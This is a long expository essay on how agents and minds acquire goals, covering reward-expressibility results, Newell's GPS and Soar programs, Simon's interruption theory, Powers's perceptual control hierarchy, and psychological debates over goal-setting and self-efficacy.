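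In one of their examples, a night watchman walks back and forth between two rooms and sets a lamp in each to red or green. Alice wants the lamps to differ and doesn't mind which is which. Let R₁ and G₁ be the total reward he collects for always choosing red or green in the first room, and R₂ and G₂ the same for the second room. Alice needs both R₁ + G₂ and G₁ + R₂ to be larger than R₁ + R₂ and G₁ + G₂. This is impossible, because the two totals she wants to be large have the same sum as the two she wants to be small, R₁ + R₂ + G₁ + G₂. In another example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction.

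Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly all the settings they tried, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial worlds for each setting. The proportion of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that produces a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if none does. They proved that a task may be expressible in each of several worlds even though no single reward works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which world Bob will be in.

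The watchman's case is easily fixed by letting the reward depend on the colour of the lamp he has just left. Alice can then pay him whenever that colour differs from the colour of the lamp he is at now. The impossibility therefore depends on how much of the past the reward can take into account. If it could take all of the past into account, some reward could again be found to fit any behaviour.

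Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They represented goals as preferences over histories and added a fifth condition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Suppose the same first step, t, comes before two different futures. The new condition is that the step multiplies the strength of the preference between those futures by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Preferences that meet all five conditions, and no others, have a utility of the form

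utility of (step t, then the rest) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of the rest

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Alice's wish breaks the new condition. After a red lamp she prefers green next, and after a green lamp she prefers red, so the first step reverses her preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that.

Some sensible goals violate the older conditions too. Bowling and colleagues discuss tasks that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. For example, a clinic might want to treat as many patients as possible each day without spending more than £10,000 a day on average. Plan A treats 50 patients for £10,000 and plan B treats 80 for £12,000, so the clinic prefers A. Plan C treats 20 for £4,000. If the clinic follows C on half the days, it can afford B on the others and will treat an average of 50 patients a day, compared with 35 if it combines C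 with A. It now prefers B to A, which violates independence. The clinic is sensibly pursuing a goal, and even optimising in the ordinary sense, but no single utility for each plan will reproduce its choices.

Later work adds more difficult cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as never getting into a position it can't return from. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the five conditions settle the hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is directed towards goals without having an objective of this kind.

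These results partly support Newell. A standard reward can't express some recognisable goals, so having a goal does not by itself make an agent a maximiser of reward. But the results also show that he was too hasty in his footnote. When an agent's preferences do meet the conditions, the utility function can predict a great many choices from a few numbers, which is very different from listing everything the agent will do.

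### Three different claims

Someone who says a system "optimises an objective" may mean that the objective describes the system's behaviour, that the system contains the objective, or that the system chose it.

When a control loop holds a cursor on its target with a gain of 2, its behaviour minimises a cost that weights error four times as heavily as effort. But the loop only multiplies the error by −2. It doesn't store the number 4 or compare costs.

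We can build a second controller that behaves identically but stores the weights given to error and effort and calculates its gain from them. We have to change the situation to tell the two apart. Suppose the cursor begins to drift away from the target like the broom, so that a goes from 0 to 1, and the second controller can detect this. It recalculates and raises its gain to 1 + √5, or about 3.2, while the simple loop keeps its gain of 2. If we still describe the simple loop as optimising a trade-off between error and effort, the formula now gives q/r = 0, which means error has no weight, even though nothing in the loop has changed.

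By this test people look more like the second controller, because they change how they respond when an experimenter changes what the stick does. This is good but not conclusive evidence that something in them represents what they are trying to achieve, since they could instead have learned a separate habit for each kind of stick. An unfamiliar machine is therefore a better test.

According to Newell, a system that contains a goal has, at the level of the program, a description of the desired state, a record that the agent desires it, and related information such as useful methods and earlier attempts. He also insisted that the knowledge level is a real feature of some systems and not just an observer's way of looking at them, and he thought the philosopher Daniel Dennett differed from him on this. A system can lack a knowledge level, just as most electrical circuits are not computers, whereas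 any system can be described in terms of utility unless we impose a limit.

The second controller contains an objective, but an engineer set it by typing in the prices. If she had typed in different prices, the controller would have pursued a different objective in the same way. Bowling and colleagues' main result applies whether an agent holds the preferences itself or a designer holds them on the agent's behalf. The result takes those preferences as given, so it can't show who chose them. A reward used to train a program also may not be an objective that the trained program contains.

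The princess contains her goals in the fullest sense. She could tell us what they are, and she found out the secret of the doors because of them. When she nods, she chooses which of them to pursue, and on Newell's account nothing in her knowledge or goals determines that choice. But she did not choose to love the man or to resent her rival.

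## How do Newell's own programs create goals?

The princess already has the goals that trouble her when she reaches the arena. Newell's programs also start with a given goal, a problem that a person wants solved, but they then create many more. The best known of these programs are the General Problem Solver (GPS), which he developed with Simon and Shaw from 1957, and Soar, which he and his colleagues John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom had running by 1982.

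### Means-ends analysis

GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal and picks the most important difference between them. Then it looks for an operator (an action it can take) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator's conditions hold, GPS applies it and compares again. If a condition doesn't hold, GPS creates a new goal of meeting that condition and repeats the procedure for that goal.

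A man wants to visit his sister, who lives forty miles north, but finds that his car has no fuel. He has an empty can in the garage.

| Goal | Difference | Operator | Unmet condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at his sister's house | Forty miles | Drive there | Fuel in the tank |
| Have fuel in the tank | The tank is empty | Pour some in from the can | A full can |
| Have a full can | The can is empty | Walk to the petrol station and fill it | None |

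He already has everything he needs to walk, so he can now act. He walks to the petrol station, fills the can, walks back, pours the petrol into the tank and drives off, completing the most recent goal first. If the petrol station is half a mile to the south, his first move takes him away from his sister's house. A simple control loop with the distance to her house as its error would never produce this move, for the same reason that it would keep the frog under the glass.

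GPS itself worked on symbols. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows it through a short logic exercise, which is to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R" using a list of permitted rewriting rules. GPS finds that both formulas have two halves joined by "and" and contain the same letters, but R is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. It creates a goal to reduce this difference. GPS has a table that links each kind of difference to the rules that can reduce it. For differences of position, it first considers a rule for swapping two statements joined by "or", but rejects it because the main connective here is "and". The corresponding rule for "and" works. In two more rounds, GPS turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q" and then swaps the P and the Q.

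This took ten goals. A separate part of the program, which Newell called the Experimenter, supplied the original problem, and GPS created the other nine goals.

### Is this a feedback loop?

GPS measures a difference, acts to reduce it and measures again, much as a thermostat does. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a similar feedback unit of behaviour in 1960. If "feedback" means any process that uses the remaining distance from a goal to select the next action, GPS uses feedback.

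But a thermostat's errors differ only in size and sign, and it responds to all of them with the same heater, whereas GPS finds different kinds of differences and uses the kind to choose which operator to try. GPS also keeps a record of each goal and of earlier attempts to reach it. Each record took up 100 to 150 of the machine's roughly 32,000 words of memory. With these records, GPS can return to a goal it failed to reach and try something different. It also checks whether a new goal duplicates an old one, which helps prevent it from going in circles.

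GPS can also reject a subgoal. The programmers rank the kinds of difference by difficulty, and GPS compares the difference it is about to work on with the earlier ones. In the logic exercise, changing a connective inside one half of the formula ranked as easier than exchanging the two halves, so GPS went ahead. A control loop has no comparable step, since it doesn't evaluate whether its error is worth reducing.

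Means-ends analysis therefore keeps the basic idea of feedback and adds a memory, a choice of actions and the ability to apply the whole procedure to its own subgoals. The mathematics of gain and delay doesn't help predict what GPS will do. The prediction depends mostly on the table that links differences to operators. To prepare GPS for a new type of task, a programmer had to supply this table, along with the operators, the kinds of difference and their order of difficulty. The version that Newell described in 1963 had this information for symbolic logic and for one puzzle, in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river.

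### Problem spaces and impasses

*Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) describes a more general way of creating subgoals. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and operators that turn one state into another. The paper's main example is the eight puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The states are the arrangements of the tiles, and the operators slide a neighbouring tile into the gap.

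Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, every rule whose conditions hold adds its conclusions to a temporary memory, until no rule can add anything more. Some rules propose operators. Others express preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, that an operator should be rejected, or that it doesn't matter which of two Soar uses. A fixed procedure then works out the choice that these preferences imply.

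If they don't imply a choice, Soar has reached an impasse. Laird and colleagues distinguished four kinds:

- In a tie, there are several acceptable options and not enough preferences to choose between them.
- In a conflict, one preference ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.
- In a no-change impasse, the step produces nothing new, often because Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.
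- In a rejection, the rules have ruled out every option.

(The current manual from the Soar project lists three: no operator to choose, no way to choose between several, and not enough knowledge to apply the chosen one.)

Whenever Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a subgoal to resolve it, and no programmer has to write a rule for when to do this. Laird and colleagues called this automatic subgoaling and thought it was Soar's most novel feature. It gives Soar a type of goal missing from the example of the empty petrol can, in which the man's subgoals were to change something in the world. If he had two possible roads to his sister's house and no reason to prefer either, a Soar model of him would also adopt the goal of choosing a road.

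### A tie, from impasse to resolution

Here is an eight puzzle from the 1986 paper, with a square for the gap.

| Present board | Desired board |
|---|---|
| 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 6 4 | 8 □ 4 |
| 7 □ 5 | 7 6 5 |

The 6 can slide down, the 7 can slide right, or the 5 can slide left. If no rule ranks these three moves, Soar reaches a tie and creates a subgoal to choose one of them. It switches to another problem space, whose operators evaluate the moves one at a time, and begins with the 6. But it has no rule that gives the value of this move directly, so it reaches a no-change impasse and creates a second subgoal, below the first, to find the value. It does this by trying the move on a copy of the puzzle that it sets up in memory.

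The programmers have supplied a rule that scores a move 1 if it takes a tile into its desired cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its desired cell, and 0 if the tile is in the wrong place both before and after. The 6 belongs in the middle of the bottom row, so moving it down scores 1. The 7 and the 5 are already where they belong, so moving either scores −1. Soar therefore ranks the 6 above both of the others. This resolves the tie and ends both subgoals, and Soar moves the 6 on the actual board.

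Soar also learns from the episode. When a subgoal ends, a process called chunking turns the result into a new rule. Soar traces the result back to the facts it depended on and uses them as the rule's conditions. The rule from this evaluation gives a score of 1 to any move that takes a tile into its desired cell. It applies to every tile, not just the 6, because the calculation never used the number on the tile. The next time Soar has to evaluate a move like this, the rule supplies the score immediately and there is no impasse.

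### What the experiments showed

Laird and colleagues had tried Soar on about two dozen tasks, including noughts and crosses, syllogisms and diagnosing disease, though some were only small demonstrations. Soar used several standard search methods that nobody had programmed as separate procedures. In the eight puzzle, for example, its repeated comparisons amount to hill climbing, which means always taking the step that brings the largest immediate improvement. This required only a way to score a board and a rule for preferring higher scores.

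Soar examined 20 states to solve one eight puzzle with chunking off. With chunking on, it examined 15, because rules it learned early in the puzzle helped later on. When it solved the puzzle again, it examined only 10. When Soar instead started afresh and first learned from a quite different eight puzzle, it needed 16 states to solve the original one.

A harder test used R1, a program of about 3,300 rules that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how to assemble its customers' computers. Laird and colleagues rebuilt part of R1 in Soar and gave it one small customer order. With no advice on which operators to prefer, Soar made 1,731 decisions. Two handwritten rules of advice reduced this to 243, and eight more reduced it to 150. Chunking without any handwritten advice reduced the 1,731 decisions to 485 on the first attempt and to 7 on the second.

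The 7 came from a second attempt at the same order, for which Soar had stored the answers. The 485 is better evidence, because Soar had never seen that order before. A larger test with 15 orders suggests that the rules did not carry over very well from one order to another. The number of decisions fell by 14% during Soar's first round of learning, mainly because of what it had learned earlier in the same order. Rules learned from other orders had a small effect, which was sometimes harmful because a rule that was too general could send the search in the wrong direction. After two rounds of learning, the total had fallen by 84%, but Soar was repeating the same 15 orders.

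Soar also offers one answer to how the princess would choose, a question Newell's knowledge level left open. A version of Soar could have one rule that ranks the lady's door higher because the man would live, and another that ranks the tiger's door higher because the rival would lose him. These rules would conflict, and Soar would create a subgoal to resolve the conflict. If it found no solution, its default rules would reject both doors, and it would have to look for something else to do. A version with no ranking would reach a tie. If it couldn't resolve the tie, its default rules would treat the doors as equally good, and it would pick one at random. Laird and colleagues had little experience with conflicts, though, and little confidence in how Soar handled them.

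### Where the top goal comes from

In Soar, a preference can be about a problem space, a state or an operator, but not a goal. The fixed part of the program creates, selects and ends goals, and Laird and colleagues wrote that these functions are "not objects of volition for Soar".

This restriction matters less than it may seem, because many operators are tasks in their own right. When Soar worked on a computer order, for example, it could select an operator for configuring a cabinet or a circuit board. No single rule could carry out such an operator, so selecting it led to an impasse and then to a subgoal. By choosing between operators, Soar therefore chooses what to pursue next. It also checks all its active goals continuously, and if a choice higher up changes, it drops every goal that depended on that choice. If the man's sister rings to say she is away, a Soar model of him could drop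 the trip, along with the goals of filling the tank and filling the can.

In Soar, only the goals below the top one arise from impasses, although Laird and colleagues stated as a basic hypothesis that all goals do. For the eight puzzle, they wrote the top goal, named "solve-eight-puzzle", into Soar's memory, along with descriptions of the starting board and the desired board. They hoped that Soar would eventually acquire such tasks from the outside world, and they listed acquiring new tasks automatically among the abilities it lacked.

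Newell's general theory also takes the goal as given, much as the equation for the heated room takes r. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) distinguishes the architecture, which is the fixed structure of a mind, from the other main influences on behaviour, which are the person's goal, surroundings and knowledge. In this account a goal is more than a number on a dial, because it combines knowledge of a desired situation with a commitment to govern one's behaviour so as to bring that situation about.

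### One processor and many goals

GPS worked on one problem at a time, whereas a person has to eat, sleep, work and notice traffic. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thought nearly always serves several motives at once and begins in close association with emotion, and that computer programs lacked these features. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) accepted that most existing programs seemed to have a single top-level goal, but tried to show that programs of the same general type could serve many goals.

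Simon assumed that the mind is mainly a serial processor that can attend to only a few things at a time. Such a system needs ways to stop working on one goal so that it can start on another, and Simon described four. A chess player may look for a move that gives checkmate and stop when she finds it. She may settle for a move that wins at least a pawn, which Simon called satisficing. She may run out of time and play the best move she has found so far, or she may give up after trying every method she knows. Satisficing is also a simple way to pursue a goal without optimising, as Newell's principle of rationality allows.

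With stopping points like these, a system can pursue its goals one at a time, as long as they take up only a small part of the available time and arise early enough. For example, if an animal can live for three days on the food stored in its body and may need a full day to find more, it has to become hungry by the end of the second day, or earlier if it might be busy with something else.

Some needs are too urgent to wait in a queue, such as the need to react when a branch cracks overhead. Simon therefore added an interruption system, in which a process checks for urgent needs nearly all the time and can set aside whatever is going on. The need might come from outside, as with the branch, from the body, or from a memory that makes the person anxious. For bodily needs, he proposed that a drive grows stronger with the hours of deprivation and interrupts when it reaches a threshold. If thirst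 rises by 3 units an hour, hunger rises by 1, and both thresholds are 24, thirst will interrupt after 8 hours and hunger after 24.

Simon thought that much of what we call emotion is closely connected with such interruptions. This would explain why a task usually becomes less emotional with practice. A beginner cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can keep her balance and talk. It would also help explain why dealing with other people arouses so much emotion, since people are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings.

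Simon did not build the whole system. His evidence was EPAM, a program that modelled how people memorise nonsense syllables and could break off when a new syllable appeared, along with other people's research on the brain and on learning in animals. But his proposal fills a gap in Newell's programs with something close to a thermostat. A drive rises, triggers an action at a set level and falls when the person eats or drinks. On this account, the top-level goals come from a few quantities that must stay within limits, and symbolic problem solving works out how to achieve those goals. The person doesn't choose the limits, just as Ashby's homeostat didn't choose its own.

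Learning can change what interrupts us. A trained soldier reacts to the sound of approaching aircraft, which may have meant nothing to him before his training. This partly explains how Ferreira's personal assistant might pick out the message about the hospital. Simon allowed for such cases by supposing that associations in memory could make a quiet stimulus urgent, but he did not explain how those associations would distinguish that message from a harmless one.

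### Rewards and emotions in later versions of Soar

In 1986, Soar learned only by chunking and had no contact with an outside environment. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) described additions that included reinforcement learning and emotion. With reinforcement learning, Soar can adjust its preferences between operators according to the rewards that follow. If a delivery robot running Soar gets a reward for each parcel it delivers and a penalty for each minute it takes, it may come to prefer the ring road to the high street without anyone writing a rule about either. The robot's designers still choose the rewards and penalties.

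Emotion seems more promising as a source of goals, since it might provide an internal reward. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, built a model in Soar based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how we judge a situation, including whether it helps or hinders our goals. They then explored using the resulting emotion as a reward for learning. A program like this no longer needs someone to score each of its actions. However, if its reward depends on progress towards a goal, it must already have that goal. The design also remained experimental. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning is now an established part of Soar, but appraisal-based reward is not.

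Other recent work makes it easier to give Soar a task. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules. This could save programmers much of the work that Laird and colleagues did by hand for the eight puzzle, though someone still has to provide the description.

*Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) proposes a series of stages for machines, from having goals imposed on them, to choosing between several given goals as circumstances change, to developing new ones. Soar has reached the middle stage, particularly if we add Simon's interruptions. Whether it has reached the last depends on what counts as a new goal. It constantly creates new subgoals, including some its programmers never thought of, but none of the mechanisms described here gives it a new final goal.

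Soar changes through practice by chunking. Once it has practised enough, it has a rule that gives the answer directly, so it reaches no impasse and doesn't create the subgoal. Chunking therefore turns a subgoal into a habit, which doesn't explain how practice turned playing the piano into an end for the boy who took it up to earn a bicycle.

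## Can a hierarchy of feedback loops set its own goals?

A control loop must get its reference value from outside itself, but the source can be another loop in the same person. Control theorists therefore explain goals with a hierarchy of loops, in which higher loops act by setting the reference values of lower ones. William Powers gave the fullest version of this explanation.

### From the hammer to the hierarchy

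In 1960, Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed a feedback unit of behaviour called the TOTE unit, short for test-operate-test-exit. In one of their examples, a carpenter hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, he strikes it and tests again. When it is flush, he exits and goes on to something else. Striking contains smaller units, in which he lifts the hammer if it is down and brings it down if it is up. A long plan, such as building a shed, could consist of units nested many levels deep.

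The units in such a plan mostly take turns, while Powers's loops all run at once. Powers worked out the basic theory in the 1950s with his colleagues R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland, and set it out at length in 1973 in *The Control of Perception*. Only the lowest loops in his hierarchy move muscles. The higher loops act by changing the reference values of the loops below them.

Suppose a woman is driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 50 metres behind a van going at the same speed. It starts to rain. The drive now seems more dangerous than she likes, so she wants a gap of 75 metres. To widen the gap, she has to go more slowly than the van for a while. Let her target speed be the van's speed minus 0.1 metres per second for each metre the gap is too short, which gives 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 metres per second.

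| Loop | What it measures | Target before the rain | Target as the rain begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How dangerous the drive seems | Low | Low |
| Distance | Gap to the van | 50 m | 75 m |
| Speed | Speed of her car | 25 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Pedal | Pressure under her foot | Enough to hold 25 m/s | Less |

As the gap widens, the target speed rises again, to 24 metres per second when the gap reaches 65 metres and 25 when it reaches 75. Three of the four targets have changed without anyone outside the car changing them.

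This arrangement divides the work well. If the road goes uphill, the speed loop raises the target for pressure on the pedal, and the distance loop doesn't have to change. If she is in a hired car with a stiff pedal, only the lowest loop has to push harder. The higher loops also work through the lower ones without switching them off. A walking robot built this way would avoid a wall by changing the target direction of its walking loops, which would continue to control the legs.

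Powers proposed nine levels. The first five control the intensity of effort, sensations, configurations (such as the position of a hand), transitions between configurations, and sequences. The other four control relationships, programs, principles and system concepts, such as someone's idea of what kind of person she is. He had physiological evidence for the lowest levels, but he admitted that experiments on the brain helped less and less from the fourth level up, and that he relied increasingly on plausible definitions. The evidence is therefore weakest for the levels where a person's larger goals would be.

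### What sets the highest targets?

The driver's target for safety stayed low throughout. We can add a loop above it whose target is getting home to her children, and another above that whose target is being a good mother. Each new loop explains the target below it but has an unexplained target of its own.

Powers saw the difficulty when he described an animal with only four levels. It could move its limbs at controlled speeds but could not select one movement over another, so its targets for movement would have to come from stimuli or from its genes. The same reasoning applies to a creature with nine levels, because it has no tenth level to set the targets of the ninth.

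He rejected the idea that a person's goals come from stimuli. In a 1993 message collected in IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, an archive of discussions among his followers, he called the idea a myth from the 1950s. Psychologists had noticed that people keep a cursor on a target and concluded that the target was the reference value. But a person can just as well keep the cursor some distance to one side, where nothing on the screen could serve as a stimulus.

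Powers's own answer had two parts. First, we inherit the proper values of some bodily quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar. Second, when these quantities stay away from those values, a separate process, which he called reorganisation, begins to change the control loops at random. It can change what a loop measures, how strongly it responds and which other loops it affects. The changes continue until the bodily error shrinks, and the arrangement in place at that point tends to stay. Ashby's homeostat searched for stable settings in much the same way, but Powers applied the idea to a hierarchy of learned skills and standards.

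A baby that is too cold, for example, may cry, kick, roll over or pull at a blanket. If pulling at the blanket works, the baby may acquire a loop that keeps the blanket up to its chin. This loop measures something new and has a new target that no existing loop calculated and no adult supplied. Years later, the child may be unable to sleep without a blanket even on a hot night, when it isn't needed for warmth.

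Adults also reason about what to do, and Powers distinguished this from reorganisation. He described the problem-solving programs of Newell, Shaw and Simon as fixed lists of instructions with choice points. New information can send such a program down a different path, but the programmer determined all the possible paths. This is a fair description of the General Problem Solver, but it fits Soar less well because Soar adds rules to itself. Those rules only store the results of Soar's earlier searches, however.

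So the hierarchy covers some kinds of goal-setting better than others. It changes reference values all the time, and the driver's target speed of 22.5 is effectively a subgoal. Choosing which goal to pursue now is harder to explain, because two high-level loops may require incompatible reference values from the same lower loop. If the driver is late but also worried about the rain, being late calls for a higher speed than the rain does. If both loops set the target speed and nothing above them resolves the conflict, she may end up at a compromise that satisfies neither.

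Reorganisation could also give a person a new final end. The boy who took up the piano to earn a bicycle may have found that playing relieved some tension, and the loop that keeps him playing may have continued after the tension had gone. Reorganisation is at least a mechanism for acquiring final ends, which Newell's programs lacked. But the boy did not choose the change, and it was governed by a standard he inherited. Powers thought that deliberate change was limited at the top of the hierarchy. In the preface to *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, he wrote that at such levels we find voluntary change "difficult, mysterious, or even impossible".

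Hunger strikers are a problem for this theory. Someone who refuses food for a cause has a growing error in an inherited quantity, so reorganisation should keep altering her loops until she eats. Some strikers do give in, but others die. Powers could say that reorganisation is sometimes too slow, or that we inherit other quantities that matter as much as food. Either may be true, but the second reply risks making the theory untestable, because a theorist could add an inherited quantity to explain any surprising behaviour.

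### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

A related objection is that reference values already contain what we wanted to explain. Saying that a man is always early because he has a loop with "being early" as its target only describes his habit again.

One reply is that assuming a reference value lets us make predictions that describing a habit doesn't. If the man controls how early he arrives, he should leave home sooner when the trains are slow and later when a colleague offers him a lift. If he is early only because his bus comes at seven, a change in the timetable will make him late, and he will do nothing about it. An experimenter can therefore disturb a quantity and see whether the person counteracts the change, as Powers did with cursors.

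Another reply is that every explanation of this kind has to stop somewhere, and that it can stop without circularity at a quantity, such as hunger, whose target doesn't come from another loop. Genes, early experience or body chemistry may set that target, and biologists can study how. If a few such quantities can account for thousands of everyday targets, the theory explains much more than it assumes.

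Both replies work well for driving and eating, but less well for someone who wants to be a good mother, because we don't know what quantity the loop would measure. She might pursue that goal by taking her son to the doctor, by refusing to take him, or by leaving him alone to sort out a quarrel. Without knowing the quantity, an experimenter can't say what would count as a disturbance or check whether she resists it. As with the birdwatcher's field guide, the difficulty is in the perception. Powers warned readers of his 1973 book not to expect predictions of what a particular person would do in a given situation, and he described his model as nearly empty of specific content, which he left to others to supply.

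### Pask's wider notion of a goal

In 1969 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask argued that his colleagues' notion of a goal-directed system was too narrow to describe people. It suited what he called "taciturn" systems, such as thermostats, where an observer has to work out the goal or decide what to call the goal. People are "language-oriented" systems, so an observer can ask them what their goal is, or ask them to adopt a different one, and they can answer in the same language.

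This matters for Powers's cursor experiments, which began with an instruction to the subject. His equations describe the subject's subsequent behaviour extremely well as that of a taciturn system. But the goal came from a conversation in which the subject could have refused it or suggested a different one.

Musicolour, a machine Pask built in the 1950s, suggests how a goal can develop between two parties. It controlled a display of coloured lights in response to a musician's playing. If the playing became repetitive, the lights responded less, so the musician would usually try something else. Neither the musician nor the machine began with a target for the performance, and the musician found out what he was trying to do partly from how the lights responded.

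Pask was right that people state, negotiate and reinterpret their goals, and a theory that leaves this out misses much of human life. But his distinction only describes what a language-oriented system can do and doesn't explain how. A control theorist could accept it all and treat conversation as one of the things that alter the highest loops. Musicolour also still had a standard that Pask had built in, which was that repetition should weaken the response.

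### Do people create their own discrepancies?

Psychologists who study motivation at work have argued about the same question with more data. Edwin Locke helped develop goal-setting theory, whose central finding is that people usually perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy or vague ones. In 1991 he criticised control theory in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*. A control loop reduces the discrepancy between a standard and the present state. Locke argued that human action begins when people create a discrepancy by choosing a goal they haven't reached, and that they reduce it afterwards.

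Locke also thought control theory made the wrong prediction. If people mainly wanted to remove discrepancies, the easiest way would be to lower their goals to whatever they had already achieved. Having no goals at all would be easier still. He quoted the psychologist Albert Bandura's observation that people who reach a standard generally set a higher one. Locke added that a hierarchy of goals only moves the problem up a level.

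Howard Klein, who had published a control theory of work motivation two years earlier, replied in *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior* (1991). He described a salesperson with a quota of $100,000 for the quarter who sells only $20,000 in the first month. To make up the difference, she aims to sell $40,000 in each of the next two months, and to do that she decides to contact ten new clients a week. She could remove the discrepancy by cutting the quota to $60,000, but that would open a larger gap in another goal, because she would lose her bonus, which she wants for a new house, which she wants for her family.

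Klein's reply answers much of Locke's argument. A loop can't lower its own goal, because the loop above sets it. And loops that only ever reduce discrepancies will still create them in the loops below. The driver's loops did this when it began to rain, and her gap of 50 metres, which had been exactly right a moment earlier, became too short.

A hierarchy can produce the pattern Bandura described. Suppose a runner wants to cut her five-kilometre time by ten seconds a month. Her time is now 25:00, so her target for next month is 24:50. When she reaches that, her target becomes 24:40. She raises her standard every time she meets it, but the loop that raises it is itself reducing a discrepancy between how fast she is improving and how fast she wants to improve. The hierarchy doesn't explain why she wants to improve by ten seconds a month, or why she wants to improve at all.

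Klein agreed that the hierarchy to some extent pushes the problem upwards until it reaches abstract standards such as moral principles, and that control theory may not satisfactorily explain where those standards come from. He added that no other theory of work motivation does either. That is a fair reply to a rival like Locke, who also took it for granted that people choose goals in order to live, but it still doesn't explain where the standards come from.

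Klein also doubted that people raise their standards as regularly as Bandura thought. People often decide that a result is good enough and turn to something else. Goal-setting research began with experimenters who gave people challenging goals, and Klein pointed out that this would have been unnecessary if people naturally set such goals for themselves.

Later evidence partly supports each side. In the experiment described in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, people worked on four kinds of intellectual problem over several trials and chose how many to do. Setting goals above past performance was not uncommon, even among people with a lot of practice. *How much do people revise their goals after success* (Theobald, 2025) reviews 28 studies and finds that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure, with larger changes when the gap between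 goal and performance is larger. So when people fall short, they bring their goals closer to what they achieved, which is some of what Locke thought they would do only if control theory were true.

This pattern is regular enough to describe with another loop. A model reported by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012) replaces the "exit" in test-operate-test-exit with a step that adjusts the goal. The adjustment grows with the discrepancy, but by less and less as the discrepancy gets bigger. Suppose a man aims for ten sales a week and adjusts his goal by half of any small gap. If he makes six sales, his next goal is eight, and if he makes fourteen, it is twelve. He is changing his own reference value, though by a rule he probably didn't choose. The rule also leaves his new goal of twelve below the fourteen sales he just made, so it can't explain people who aim higher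 than they have ever reached.

Locke and the control theorists also disagreed about feelings. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that a second loop monitors how quickly a discrepancy is shrinking. In their account, we feel good if progress is faster than some standard rate, bad if it is slower, and neutral if it matches. Locke answered that satisfaction depends on the gap between performance and the goal itself, and that a person who just meets a goal is at least minimally satisfied. He thought the rate of progress affects people's feelings only by changing how likely they think they are to succeed. The two accounts are hard to separate in ordinary life because someone who is progressing quickly usually also expects to succeed.

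### Does confidence help?

Powers made a more surprising prediction, that confidence can make people perform worse, which led to a separate dispute. Bandura had argued for years that self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do a task, improves performance, and hundreds of studies had found that confident people do better. But in a control loop, effort depends on the gap between the goal and the perceived state. Powers's model therefore predicts that someone who thinks she is nearly at her goal will ease off, and will do worse if she is mistaken.

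A student wants 80 marks in an exam and expects to gain 5 marks for each hour of study. If she thinks she would get 50 today, she plans (80 − 50)/5 = 6 hours. If she thinks she would get 70, she plans 2 hours. If her true level is 50, the extra confidence leaves her with 60 marks, 20 short of her goal.

Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues tested this with Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from the computer's response to each guess. They followed the same people from game to game. In their first paper, published in 2001, players did slightly worse in games they started with more confidence. Comparing players with each other gave the opposite result. Vancouver's *Response to Bandura* reports a correlation of 0.54 between players' average confidence and their average performance. The two results are compatible because good players are more confident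 than bad ones as a result of their skill, but any one player may become careless after a success.

In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) tested whether confidence was the cause by raising it in 43 of 87 students. Those students did worse in the next game. In a second study, of 104 students, higher confidence was associated with more logical errors, which were guesses that contradicted information the player already had. This suggests that confident players thought less carefully about the computer's responses.

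Bandura and Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that evidence from many methods showed that confidence and personal goals improve performance. They said control theory focuses on reducing discrepancies, whereas in their view people first create challenges and then work to meet them. They also dismissed Mastermind as largely a matter of luck. Some people were consistently better than others, however, which wouldn't happen in a game of pure chance. Luck does play a part, and Vancouver left out games that a player won on the first guess.

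Vancouver then studied real exams. In a 2006 study, he and Kendall asked students, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately and how long they planned to study. A given student planned less study when their estimate was higher, as the arithmetic above predicts. These data are good evidence that confidence reduces planned effort, but weak evidence that it lowers grades. The original analysis of the effect on grades gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. When Bandura objected that the software was out of date, Vancouver repeated the analysis with a newer version and got 0.051. He remarked that the estimated size of the effect had not changed, and that he had never expected to find a negative effect on grades in this study. That would require students to be badly wrong about how prepared they were and to rely heavily on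 that belief when deciding how long to study.

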